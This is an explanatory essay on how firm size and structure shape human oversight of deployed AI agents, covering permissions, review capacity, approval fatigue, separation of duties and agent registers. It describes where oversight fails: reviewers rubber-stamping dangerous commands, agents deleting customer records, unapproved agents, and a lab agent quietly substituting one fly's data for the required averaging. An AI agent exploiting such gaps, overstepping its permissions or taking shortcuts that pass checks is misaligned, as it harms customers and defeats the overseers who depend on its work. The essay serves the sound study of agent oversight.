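# How Firm Size and Structure Affect the Oversight of Deployed AI Agents

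## AI agents, oversight, and what a firm's size does and does not tell us

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions in other systems, such as running code, changing records or sending messages, with limited human input at each step. A chatbot can draft a refund letter for a person to send, but an agent with access to the payment system can issue the refund itself. The organization that uses an agent in its own operations is the agent's *deployer*. Most deployers use a model built by another company, which knows little about their customer records or payment system, so the deployer has to supervise the agent.

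*Oversight* means authorizing what an agent may do, watching what it does, stopping it or reversing its actions, and learning from its failures. It can be argued that small firms do this best because the boss sits close to the work, or that large firms do because they can afford people whose whole job is to check. Research on how organizations grow and surveys of which firms have adopted AI only partly support an assumption that both arguments tend to rely on, that small firms are informal and fast while large firms are bureaucratic and slow.

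### One repair, from request to release

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice because they pressed the checkout button twice. An employee writes up the fault and gives it to a coding agent.

Part of the authorizing happens before an employee gives the agent a task. The agent runs under an account, and whoever set up that account decided which files it can change, whether it can reach the live customer database or only a copy, and whether it can install software from the internet. That person may have made those choices months earlier with a different job in mind. The employee who types "fix the double charge" may never have seen those permissions.

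The agent then searches the code, reproduces the fault in a test copy of the shop, edits a few files, runs the automated tests, reads the errors and tries again. It may issue dozens of commands. A person could approve each one, but this is slow, and after forty harmless commands they are likely to start approving without reading. It takes less effort to log everything the agent does and set an alarm for a short list of dangerous commands, such as deleting a table of orders. To stop the agent at this stage, someone has to notice the problem in time and have the authority to interrupt its session or cancel the account's access.

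Once the tests pass, the agent submits a proposed change, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add, with a short explanation. A reviewer approves or refuses it, and somebody (perhaps the same person) releases it to the live site. This second authorization is the checkpoint most people picture when they hear "human in the loop", but the reviewer sees only the proposed code. If the agent deleted real orders while testing, the proposed code will look fine, and only the log will show the deletion.

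After the release, staff watch payments and error reports. If the repair made things worse, they can restore the previous version of the code, often within minutes. Restoring the code doesn't refund customers or recover deleted orders; to recover those orders, the shop needs a backup made beforehand. Someone should then work out how the bad repair got through and change the tests or the agent's permissions accordingly. This is the learning task, the easiest of the four to skip because the shop is working again by then.

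In a three-person shop, one person may handle account permissions, code review, release and monitoring. A bank may give each of the first three tasks to a different team and have people in another city do the overnight monitoring. The number of people involved depends partly on the firm's size and partly on how it has chosen to organize its staff.

### What changes as organizations grow

A firm's size can mean its headcount or its revenue. The two usually rise together, though a trading firm with forty staff can earn more than a cleaning contractor with four thousand. Headcount matters more directly for oversight because it limits how many people can share the four tasks, while revenue better indicates what the firm can afford to buy. Government surveys mostly sort firms by headcount and usually count those with 250 or more employees as large.

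A firm's structure is distinct from its size and has several parts. *Formalization* is the degree to which written rules, defined roles and recorded approvals govern the work. *Specialization* is how finely a firm divides work among distinct jobs. *Centralization* is how high in the hierarchy someone must be to make a given decision. Structure also includes the number of layers between the chief executive and the people doing the work.

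In the 1960s Derek Pugh, David Hickson and their colleagues, at what became Aston University in Birmingham, set out to measure specialization, formalization and centralization, which earlier writers had mostly just described. They studied 52 organizations in the English Midlands, including manufacturers, service firms and public bodies. They measured formalization by counting documents such as job descriptions, organization charts and written operating instructions. They then correlated each score with the logarithm of the number of employees. (A correlation of 1 would mean that size predicts the score perfectly, and 0 that it does not help at all.) *The Context of Organization Structures* (1969) reported correlations with size of about 0.67 for specialization by function, 0.55 for formalization and −0.39 for centralization, so larger organizations were, if anything, less centralized.

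These correlations are strong by the standards of social science, but they leave much of the variation unexplained. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.55 means that size accounts for about 30% of the differences in formalization. The results are also hard to apply to start-ups, because the Aston team sampled organizations with more than 250 employees, nearly all of which would fall in the top size class of a modern survey. The results cover how a firm of 5,000 differs from a firm of 500, and extending them to a firm of five is a guess, even if a reasonable one.

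Peter Blau, an American sociologist, found a similar result in a very different sample. In *A Formal Theory of Differentiation in Organizations* (1970), he compared 53 American employment security agencies, the state-level bodies that pay unemployment benefits and place people in jobs. Larger agencies had more distinct job titles (a correlation of about 0.78 with size) and more levels of hierarchy (about 0.60). Both increased more slowly as agencies grew, so an agency that went from 100 staff to 200 would add more titles and levels than one that went from 1,100 to 1,200. Supervisors in larger agencies also had a wider *span of control*, meaning that each was responsible for more people.

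Chris Argyris, a scholar of organizations, pointed out that Blau's agencies all operated under civil service rules, so the pattern might reflect how governments run offices more than any law of growth. Howard Aldrich reanalysed the Aston data in 1972 and argued that causation could run the other way, with heavily structured organizations needing more staff to maintain that structure. A survey taken at a single time cannot establish which comes first. The direction hardly matters for estimating how much paperwork surrounds an agent in a given firm, and headcount is a fair basis for a first guess.

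Firm size is a poor guide to who can approve the use of an AI agent. Larger organizations in the Aston studies tended to be less centralized, contrary to the popular view that big firms send every decision to the top. An engineer several layers down in a large company may be free to start an agent under a written policy, while everyone in a twelve-person firm may have to wait for the founder's approval. The Aston studies also found that concentration of authority was much more closely related to whether an organization belonged to a larger parent than to its own headcount. Small subsidiaries of large groups can therefore lack both staff and the authority to make their own decisions.

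### Do small firms adopt faster?

Small firms have generally been slower than large ones to adopt earlier technologies, even though they might be expected to move sooner because they have fewer approvals to clear. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* attributes this to shortages of capital and technical expertise and to the cost of fitting new tools into old systems.

For AI, the best American evidence comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to a rotating panel of about 1.2 million businesses and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent survey rounds in the release of October 22, 2026:

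| Employees | Share of US firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI use dips slightly after the smallest firms and then climbs with firm size, which Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) call a J-shaped pattern in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The dip is only about two percentage points, but it is harder to dismiss because it also appeared in earlier data. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) showed relatively high use among firms with one to four employees and lower rates of 3–4% in the size classes from five to 99.

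That earlier article also shows how unreliable a straight-line projection can be. The Bureau's staff calculated that, at the pace of the time, the largest firms would need another six years to reach 25% and the smallest about fifteen. Less than two years later, the largest were far past 25% and the smallest were nearly there. Some of the jump comes from a change in wording, because in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". Another break in the data is coming, because since October 19, 2026 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, with a note that this used to be called AI.

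Only about 10% of the surveyed businesses responded during the months when Bonney and colleagues asked their more detailed questions. That still produced some 117,000 responses, enough to make random error small, but a large sample does not correct for bias in who chose to reply. If firms with no interest in AI were the most likely to ignore the survey, all the rates are too high, and nobody knows whether the excess is the same for small firms as for large ones.

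Growth in AI use over the past year has not favoured small firms much either. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. By October, use was also rising in the smallest size class. The gap between large and small firms is wider in other countries. The OECD (2026) found that 52.0% of large firms across its member countries used AI in 2025, against 17.4% of small ones.

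Part of this gap is arithmetic. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, observes that a firm with more employees and operations is more likely to have some AI use to report. If every worker had the same independent 1% chance of using AI in a way the firm would report, about 4% of four-person firms and 92% of 250-person firms would answer yes, even though their workers were equally keen to use AI. Real workers do not act independently, so the example exaggerates the effect. But the measured gap, 23% against 41%, is far narrower than the example would produce, which fits Allen's reading that the smallest firms adopt AI more than their size alone would predict.

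For its *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's technology department (DSIT) commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses of at least five employees between February and May 2025. Of the large firms, 36% used AI, compared with 23% of mid-sized firms and 14% of micro firms (those with five to nine staff). Among firms that used AI, however, micro firms had a higher share of staff using it, at 38% on average compared with 20% in large firms.

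In a micro firm, 38% of the staff is two or three people, while in the smallest firm that counts as large, 20% is fifty. The micro firm therefore has a larger share of its staff using AI but far fewer users to oversee. Multiplying the adoption rate by the share of staff using AI gives a rough figure for all firms of each size, including those that haven't adopted it: about 5% of staff in micro firms and 7% in large ones. Large firms are still ahead, but by much less than the adoption rates alone suggest. The estimate is rough because it treats every firm in a size class as equal. Of the large firms that used or planned to use AI, 75% had automation in mind, compared with 47% of all firms that used or planned to use it. Automation is the category of use closest to what agents do.

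Firm age also complicates the comparison. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found higher AI use at younger firms. Because young firms are usually small, some of the speed attributed to small firms probably comes from being new. New firms have no old systems to connect and no settled habits to undo, unlike a family builder with eight staff and forty years in business.

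All these figures also cover only the use that a firm, or someone speaking for it, knows about. DSIT's interviewers asked to speak to the person in charge of technology, and the department concedes that this method cannot detect use that staff keep to themselves. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the working paper that accompanies Bonney and colleagues' data, reports that around the turn of the year 18% of American firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23%. In some firms, therefore, staff were using AI although the firm had not officially adopted it.

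### The thin evidence on agents

The figures so far cover AI of any kind, mostly text generation. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 16% of firms used AI, and only 7% of those used agents, or roughly 1% of British businesses. That figure is based on 59 respondents, too few to split by size with any confidence. It may also be inaccurate, because very few businesses in follow-up interviews could say what agentic AI was.

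The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) has since repeated the exercise with 3,503 interviews between January and April 2026. The share of firms using AI had doubled to 32%, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. There is one more recent figure on agent use by firm size, from an industry survey covered by the trade publication IDM in *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. About two in ten organizations in that survey were scaling up coding agents, compared with 31% of larger enterprises. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI, about four times the rate the Census Bureau finds among American firms, so the sample leans heavily toward AI enthusiasts and its percentages are a poor guide to business at large. Larger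 firms are still ahead, as in the other evidence.

### Three variables

If large firms are more formal and also adopt AI sooner, formality cannot slow adoption much. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, found supporting evidence in an official survey that scores companies on management practices such as tracking performance indicators, monitoring targets and reviewing how work gets done. In 2023, companies with higher scores were more likely to use AI. The score does not quite measure formalization, the survey left out firms with fewer than ten employees, and the paper makes no causal claim. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that formal procedures necessarily slow firms down.

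A firm's size, formalization and speed of adoption are therefore only loose guides to one another. Larger firms do tend to be more formalized, as the Aston team found. DSIT's interviewers heard mostly about trial and error from micro and small firms, and about formal calculations of return on investment from mid-sized and large ones. Speed is much less closely related to either size or formalization, and it is easy to find both fast and slow adopters among large and small firms.

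Amazon is large and fast. It employs more than a million people and began using coding agents on its own software early. The other three examples come from DSIT's anonymous interviewees in spring 2025, and for them "fast" means only that the firm was already using AI. A large information and communication business in the North West of England neither used AI nor planned to, though its representative thought adoption "pretty much inevitable". A micro business in the same sector, in London, was already using AI and described its way of deciding as "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary", which it attributed to being small. A small construction firm, also in the North West, preferred to wait for an established technology and leave the "trailblazing" to others. The smaller of the two information businesses was the faster one, but Amazon was faster than the small construction firm.

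## The case for small firms: supervisors close to the work

When the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to stop the double charges, she knows which customers complained, what a correct bill looks like and what a day without a working checkout would cost her. Someone in the risk department of a large retailer may know none of this about the agents on their list. The case for small firms starts from that difference:

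1. Good supervision requires knowledge of the task.
2. In a small firm, the person who starts the agent has that knowledge and bears the loss if the agent gets it wrong.
3. In a large firm, instructions and information degrade as they pass through layers of management.
4. Small firms therefore supervise agents better.

Fairly good evidence suggests that knowing the task helps people supervise it. But owners know only part of the work their firms do, and a large firm can pass some rules down to its supervisors with little loss of meaning. The argument also leaves out the time it takes to check the work, which even an owner who knows it well and has a lot to lose must find.

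### Knowing the task

Some mistakes are visible only to people who know how the work should be done. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes one from a computational biology lab where scientists test agents on ordinary lab tasks. An agent had to compare fruit flies' speed with a light on and off. The lab's rule is to average each fly's speed first and then average across the flies. The agent instead picked one fly with plenty of data and used it to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the scientists' margin of error. They noticed the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps, and a reviewer who didn't know the rule could have read the same steps without objecting.

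Passi and Singh think a supervisor needs knowledge of the work as well as the means to watch, limit and stop the agent. Without that knowledge, a supervisor may not know when to pause the agent, even with a button to do so.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured the value of expertise on a much larger scale, using about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A model read the transcripts and rated how much each user seemed to know about the task and whether the session succeeded. Novices reached "verified success", which required hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. These figures compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%.

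Expertise meant knowledge of the task's subject. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce would rate as an expert. Users outside software occupations reached verified success in 26% of sessions, close to the 30% for those in software.

This is good news for a shop owner who can't code, but it gives her little advantage over a large firm. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so an owner who knows her whole business thoroughly should do only slightly better than a competent employee who knows one part of a large firm. The ratings are also somewhat circular, because one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and that may depend on how well the session was going.

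### The owner as supervisor

An owner who supervises everything has to supervise work she doesn't understand. A baker may use one agent for her accounts and another for her website while being a novice at both accounting and web development, whereas a supermarket chain can have an accountant and a web developer supervise those agents.

Knowing less about the work tends to make people trust the agent more. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit". Another admitted to trusting the model whenever it used a code library they had never worked with.

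Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, who are at Microsoft. They started their own agents and checked the results themselves, so an agent's supervisor can be close to the work even in a very large firm. One developer read and approved every line of code because colleagues in meetings would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked.

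Developers at the large firm were somewhat removed from the agents' settings. One said that another team had set up the agent and had probably chosen the model too. The owner of a small firm can change such settings herself in an afternoon, if she knows they exist. Even some of these experienced developers had kept the default settings.

The owner also has a strong reason to care about mistakes, because many of them cost her money, though customers bear some of the losses too, as when an agent deleted customer records at the software company PocketOS. But reviewing an agent's work takes time she could spend with customers, and if the agent's new feature will bring in money, she is the person most tempted to approve it without careful review. Large firms can reduce that temptation by separating duties so that no one person both carries out and approves a consequential action.

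Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information. An owner always has formal authority over her agents. But if she approves a change because the agent's summary sounds sensible and she has no time to find out more, the agent has in effect made the decision.

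### What gets lost between layers

The best-known account of how large organizations lose control is the economist Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a recognizable cat. Williamson treated a hierarchy as the same kind of chain.

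Let *a* be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. An organization with *n* levels has *n* − 1 links between them. If every link loses the same proportion and nobody repairs the loss, the fraction that survives from top to bottom is *a*^(*n*−1). The table shows the result for three values of *a*:

| Levels | *a* = 0.95 | *a* = 0.90 | *a* = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
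| 2 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 81% | 64% |
| 4 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 6 | 77% | 59% | 33% |

At *a* = 0.9, an owner who instructs her staff directly keeps 90% of what she intended, while the head of a six-level company keeps 59%. The quality of each link matters as much as the number of links, so a careful four-level company keeps more (86%) than an owner who gives vague instructions (80%).

The number of levels depends on the number of workers and on each manager's span of control. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) explains that a hundred workers need three levels if every manager handles ten people and four if every manager handles five. Narrower spans give managers more time for each subordinate, which should raise *a*, but they add links. Six levels can cover about 3,000 front-line workers with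 spans of five, or 100,000 with spans of ten.

Suppose the chief executive of a six-level company decides that agents may not touch live systems without a person's approval. Her head of technology passes this on as a rule only about changes to live systems, so agents may read live customer data freely. A director exempts emergency repairs. A department head takes "approval" to mean one approval per project. A team leader assumes that the test system doesn't count as live, although it stores a password that also opens the live database. The engineer at the bottom sets up the agent's account. Nobody has disobeyed, and each interpretation was reasonable enough, but the agent can now delete live orders without asking anyone.

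The 59% can be read to mean that 59 of every hundred agent accounts in the company end up with the restrictions the chief executive wanted. In a two-level firm, 90 would. Either firm could still lose a database, since one badly restricted account may be enough.

Information also changes on its way up. In *The Hierarchical Erosion Effect*, Gibson, Birkinshaw and colleagues analysed answers from 4,243 employees at four levels in 38 business units and found that employees at lower levels viewed the same practices less favourably. An executive who asks only her direct subordinates how well agent reviews are working will probably get an overly favourable answer. However, the data concern opinions, so they can't be used to estimate *a*.

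Other economists doubted that losses must build up in this way. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that layers need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could keep errors in check. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments. They reject the second because no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original.

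That reply works for a message passed on by word of mouth. But a chief executive can publish her rule so that the engineer reads the original, and she can have someone compare the agents' accounts with it. Some rules don't have to go through managers at all. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Garner Health used a central setting to change how Claude Code asks all 550 of its employees for permission. A setting like this reaches every employee unchanged, including any mistake in it. Williamson's model fits rules that people have to interpret, such as what counts as an emergency, much better than rules that software can enforce.

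Small firms can also acquire layers without hiring anyone. If an owner instructs a coordinating agent, which hands out tasks to other agents, her two-level firm has three levels. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that small misunderstandings can spread quickly down such chains if each agent passes on its instructions without questioning them. Checking the chain also takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. At 250 words a minute, an owner would need almost half an hour to read them.

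### Enough hours to look

The main objection to the case for small firms is that owners have too little time. A simple formula gives the time that reviewing takes:

review hours per day = agents × actions per agent per day × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ 60

The two firms below are invented. In both, each agent takes 40 actions a day, and the firm wants a person to spend three minutes on a quarter of them.

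| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 12 | 4,000 |
| Actions per day | 480 | 160,000 |
| Reviews wanted per day | 120 | 40,000 |
| Hours needed | 6 | 2,000 |
| Reviewers | 2 | 250 |
| Hours available | 2 | 1,500 |
| Share of wanted reviews done | 33% | 75% |
| Share of all actions reviewed | 8% | 19% |

Both firms do fewer reviews than they want, and the small firm falls further short. Its two reviewers can each spare an hour a day, while the large firm's reviewers each spend six hours a day reviewing. The small firm therefore has six agents for every hour of review, and the large firm has fewer than three. If the small firm had four agents instead of twelve, it would complete all the reviews it wanted, a larger share than the large firm completes.

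Nobody has published figures on how many agents real firms run for each hour of review. DSIT found that among firms using AI, micro firms had a larger share of their staff using it than large firms did. This makes a shortage of reviewers in small firms plausible, but the survey didn't count agents. A large firm can also close the gap more easily, by hiring another 84 reviewers. The small firm needs four more hours of review a day, which isn't enough work for a full-time job but is more than the owner can fit into the evenings.

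The formula also treats every action as equally worth reviewing. Most firms would do better to check all refunds and deletions and skip most file searches, which cuts review hours without letting through the worst mistakes. Someone has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and an owner's knowledge of the business does help with that.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Software can take over part of the reviewing, and the limit then depends on what remains. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models this for managers and their subordinates. Each subordinate takes up a fraction *c* of the manager's time:

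*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + γ*K*)

Here *c*₀ is the fraction without AI, *K* is the amount of AI the firm uses to coordinate work, γ is how effectively that AI saves managers' time, and *f* is the time per subordinate spent on decisions only a person can make. The largest possible span of control is 1/*c*. As *K* grows, *c* shrinks towards *f*, so the span rises towards a limit of 1/*f*. If *f* were zero, the span could grow without limit.

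In the invented small firm, each agent needs 30 minutes of review a day. Suppose 10 of those minutes go to decisions that need a person and 20 to routine checks. The reviewers have two hours a day between them, so they can handle four agents. If software took over half of the routine checks, they could handle six, and if it took over all of them, twelve. A thirteenth agent would need more of their time, however good the software became. The large firm would have enough reviewers for its 4,000 agents once software saved seven and a half minutes a day per agent.

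Farach reserves *f* for consequential decisions where the alternatives are hard to try out first, such as whether a newspaper should print a contested story. An online shop can easily try a checkout repair in a test copy and discard it if it fails, but it can't do the same with an email to every customer. Test copies and backups let one person supervise more agents because fewer decisions need careful thought beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues likewise argue for stricter limits on irreversible tasks, such as financial trades.

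Farach assumes a value for *f*, which nobody has measured. His model describes people managing people, and he notes that applying it to agents would need a separate test. Still, *f* seems unlikely to be zero as long as a firm wants a person to make some of the decisions. The cap applies to each supervisor, not the whole firm, so a large company can add supervisors, but a founder who insists on being the only reviewer has to limit the number of agents.

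### How people supervise agents in practice

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed commands it must never run, worked out a plan with it and split the job into small pieces. Few watched the agent while it worked. They reviewed the result after it finished, and if they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

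They used shortcuts to keep up. Many assumed the agent had followed the plan, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Others skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. All of these shortcuts could miss the deleted orders in the checkout example.

Most of these developers worked for wealthy firms, where the cost of running agents hardly affected how they supervised them, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks. A founder with less time and bigger tasks would probably rely more on the same shortcuts, but this is a guess because the study had no comparison group of small firms. Passi worked on both this study and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so their agreement about the difficulty of reviewing is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

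Passi and Singh also describe a quicker check. A biologist who uses agents to analyse how flies walk first looks at a plot of the left and right front legs' movement. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines move together, something has gone wrong. A shop owner could similarly watch the day's total refunds. Such a check takes seconds, but it catches only errors that affect the one thing it shows. The biologist's plot still looks fine if the agent shifts all its labels by one video frame.

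Teams that put agents into regular use often limit them so that there is less to supervise. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who build agents, run from July to October 2025, and analyses 86 systems in use or on trial. It also draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 systems, at organizations from start-ups to global companies. Among respondents who answered these optional questions, 68% (of 60) said their agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% (of 31) relied on people to judge its output. Some of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could diagnose a fault but an engineer had to repair it. Others made agents work in a sealed-off copy of the system and ran automatic checks before anything reached the live one.

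Two of the teams also rationed their experts' time by having a second model score its confidence in each answer. The experts saw only the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest. A founder could copy most of these methods, and read-only access costs almost nothing. The researchers recruited participants largely through their own networks and events for people who build agents, so the practices they found are probably better than the average firm's. They did not break down the results by firm size.

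Anthropic found that each instruction to Claude Code set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Experts got about twelve actions per instruction and novices about five, so the people best able to check an agent also have more to check after each instruction.

### Approving by habit

Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's data from early 2026, as reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%. Anthropic thinks users are switching from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. It also cautioned in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that Claude Code then asked before every action by default,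 so some users may just have been adjusting the product to suit themselves. A founder who supervises this way has to notice trouble as it happens, which is hard while serving a customer.

Clicking through every request may be no safer. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which one ordinary request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

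By the review formula, a firm that reviews a quarter of its agents' actions, with reviewers who catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones they see, stops about 3% of all dangerous actions. Doubling the review hours would raise that to only about 7%. Fatigue may favour the small firm, because its two reviewers each make 20 checks a day while the large firm's each make 120. The testers were answering quick prompts, however, so a three-minute review should catch more.

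They were also working in a test environment where nothing they cared about could break. Someone whose own business is at stake might well be more careful, as the case for small firms would predict, but the experiment had no such group. Anthropic also had an interest in publishing the result, because it was introducing an automated check that approves safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

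The company made the check the default on its individual and team plans that month, but kept it optional at first on its enterprise plan to give administrators time to review the change. A large customer could therefore ask a specialist whether to accept it, while a founder on a smaller plan might see only an on-screen notice.

The same users who approved nearly every request rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. The gap suggests that people think harder about a whole plan than about one command in a long series, though plans may also contain more to dislike. A founder with one hour a day should probably spend it reading plans rather than approving commands one by one, as long as the agent's account can't do serious damage when it departs from the plan. The automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes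 changes to live systems themselves.

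## The case for large firms: separate people who authorize, check and audit

When an owner writes the request, reads the agent's plan and approves the result, she judges her own decisions at every step, and she wants the checkout working by Friday. A large firm can give the final approval to someone who doesn't care about Friday. The case for large firms builds on that:

1. People overlook faults in work they want finished.
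2. Independent checkers catch some of those faults.
3. Only larger firms can pay for independent checkers.
4. Large firms therefore supervise agents better.

There is good reason to think independent checkers help. A second checker can cut the number of bad actions by four-fifths if both people check properly, but may not cut it at all if they don't. Small firms also have cheap substitutes for much of the checking.

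A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much a checker's own interests matter. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists found in a 2013 paper that these auditors commonly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the experiment instead used auditors who were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less in response. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from independence alone.

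Staff who check a company's agents are also paid by the company, so their independence is a matter of degree. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a practical standard: someone should challenge a decision before anyone acts on it, and that person's pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the decision going ahead. The paper is mainly about companies that build AI models, but it raises the same questions about companies that use them. A reviewer in a risk department can meet this standard, but an owner can't, nor can an engineer whose bonus depends on the launch.

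### Splitting a job between several people

Accountants have long relied on separation of duties, so that nobody approves their own work. In a purchasing department, one clerk adds new suppliers to the list, another approves invoices and a third compares the payments with the bank statement. A clerk who wants to pay an invented supplier then needs an accomplice, and if someone mistypes an account number, two colleagues might notice.

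Agents can undo this separation without anyone intending it. An agent often works with the permissions of the employee who started it. If the clerk who adds suppliers and the clerk who approves invoices both connect their accounts to the same agent, that agent can add a fake supplier and approve its invoices, which neither clerk could do alone.

A manager can also direct both the agent that writes a change and the agent that approves it. The log will show two accounts, even though only one person had to think the change was a good idea. To keep the duties separate, the firm has to give each agent its own account with narrow permissions and put different people in control of the agent that acts and the approval that releases its work.

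### One refund agent in a large retailer

Many large companies divide oversight according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promoted in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and revised in 2020. The first line is the operating staff, who run the business and are responsible for its risks. The second is the *compliance function* and other risk staff, who set rules and monitor whether people follow them but don't run the operation they check. The third is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board, so that the managers it examines can't easily suppress its findings.

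Suppose a retailer with 20,000 employees wants an agent to refund customers whose parcels arrive late. The head of customer service proposes it. She writes the agent's instructions because she knows what a fair refund is and which customers tend to claim refunds they aren't owed. Her supervisors watch the complaints once the agent is running.

The risk staff look at what the agent could do wrong. She has asked for it to be able to refund up to $500, but they set the limit at $50 because almost all late parcels are worth less than that. They also refuse to let the agent change customers' bank details. They won't check every refund, but they set an alarm on the daily total and can suspend the agent's account if the alarm goes off.

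They then enter the agent in a *register*, a list of every agent the company runs. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Refund customers for late parcels |
| Owner | Head of customer service, by name |
| Permissions | Read orders; issue refunds up to $50 each |
| Daily limit | $5,000 in total |
| Who can stop it | Any shift supervisor |
| Last test of the stop | 3 November 2026 |
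| Retirement date | 30 June 2027 |

The retirement date matters because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues warn, an agent can go on following orders from someone who left the job long ago. If the head of customer service takes another job in March, her successor may not know that the agent exists. With a retirement date, the agent's account expires on 30 June unless a named person renews it, and that person has to decide whether the company still wants late parcels handled this way.

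Six months after the launch, an internal auditor asks the payment system's administrators for a list of every account that can issue refunds and finds one that isn't in the register. A regional office has been using it to run an *unapproved agent*, one that works without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for overseeing it. The auditor also picks forty refunds and traces each to a late parcel. She then asks a shift supervisor to stop the registered agent and times how long it takes.

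That last test is easy to skip. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop a system as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. In some companies, nobody outside the operating staff has that power. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, criticize governance committees that can recommend but never enforce. Their paper promotes their own software design and relies on other people's surveys, but the complaint is plausible enough. If the retailer's risk staff could only ask the head of customer service to consider a lower limit, the agent would probably still be refunding up to $500.

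Having staff to keep a register doesn't guarantee a good one, either. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a US Government Accountability Office review of AI inventories at 20 federal agencies, which found that only five agencies had comprehensive data on each use. The owner of a shop with three agents could write her register on a card, and she has a much better chance of getting it right, provided her staff tell her what they have installed.

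### What a second approval is worth

At the retailer, several people can refuse a risky permission. Whether this stops more bad actions depends on how the firm combines their judgments. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organizing reviewers who sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if each successive reviewer approves it. In a *polyarchy*, any reviewer can approve it alone.

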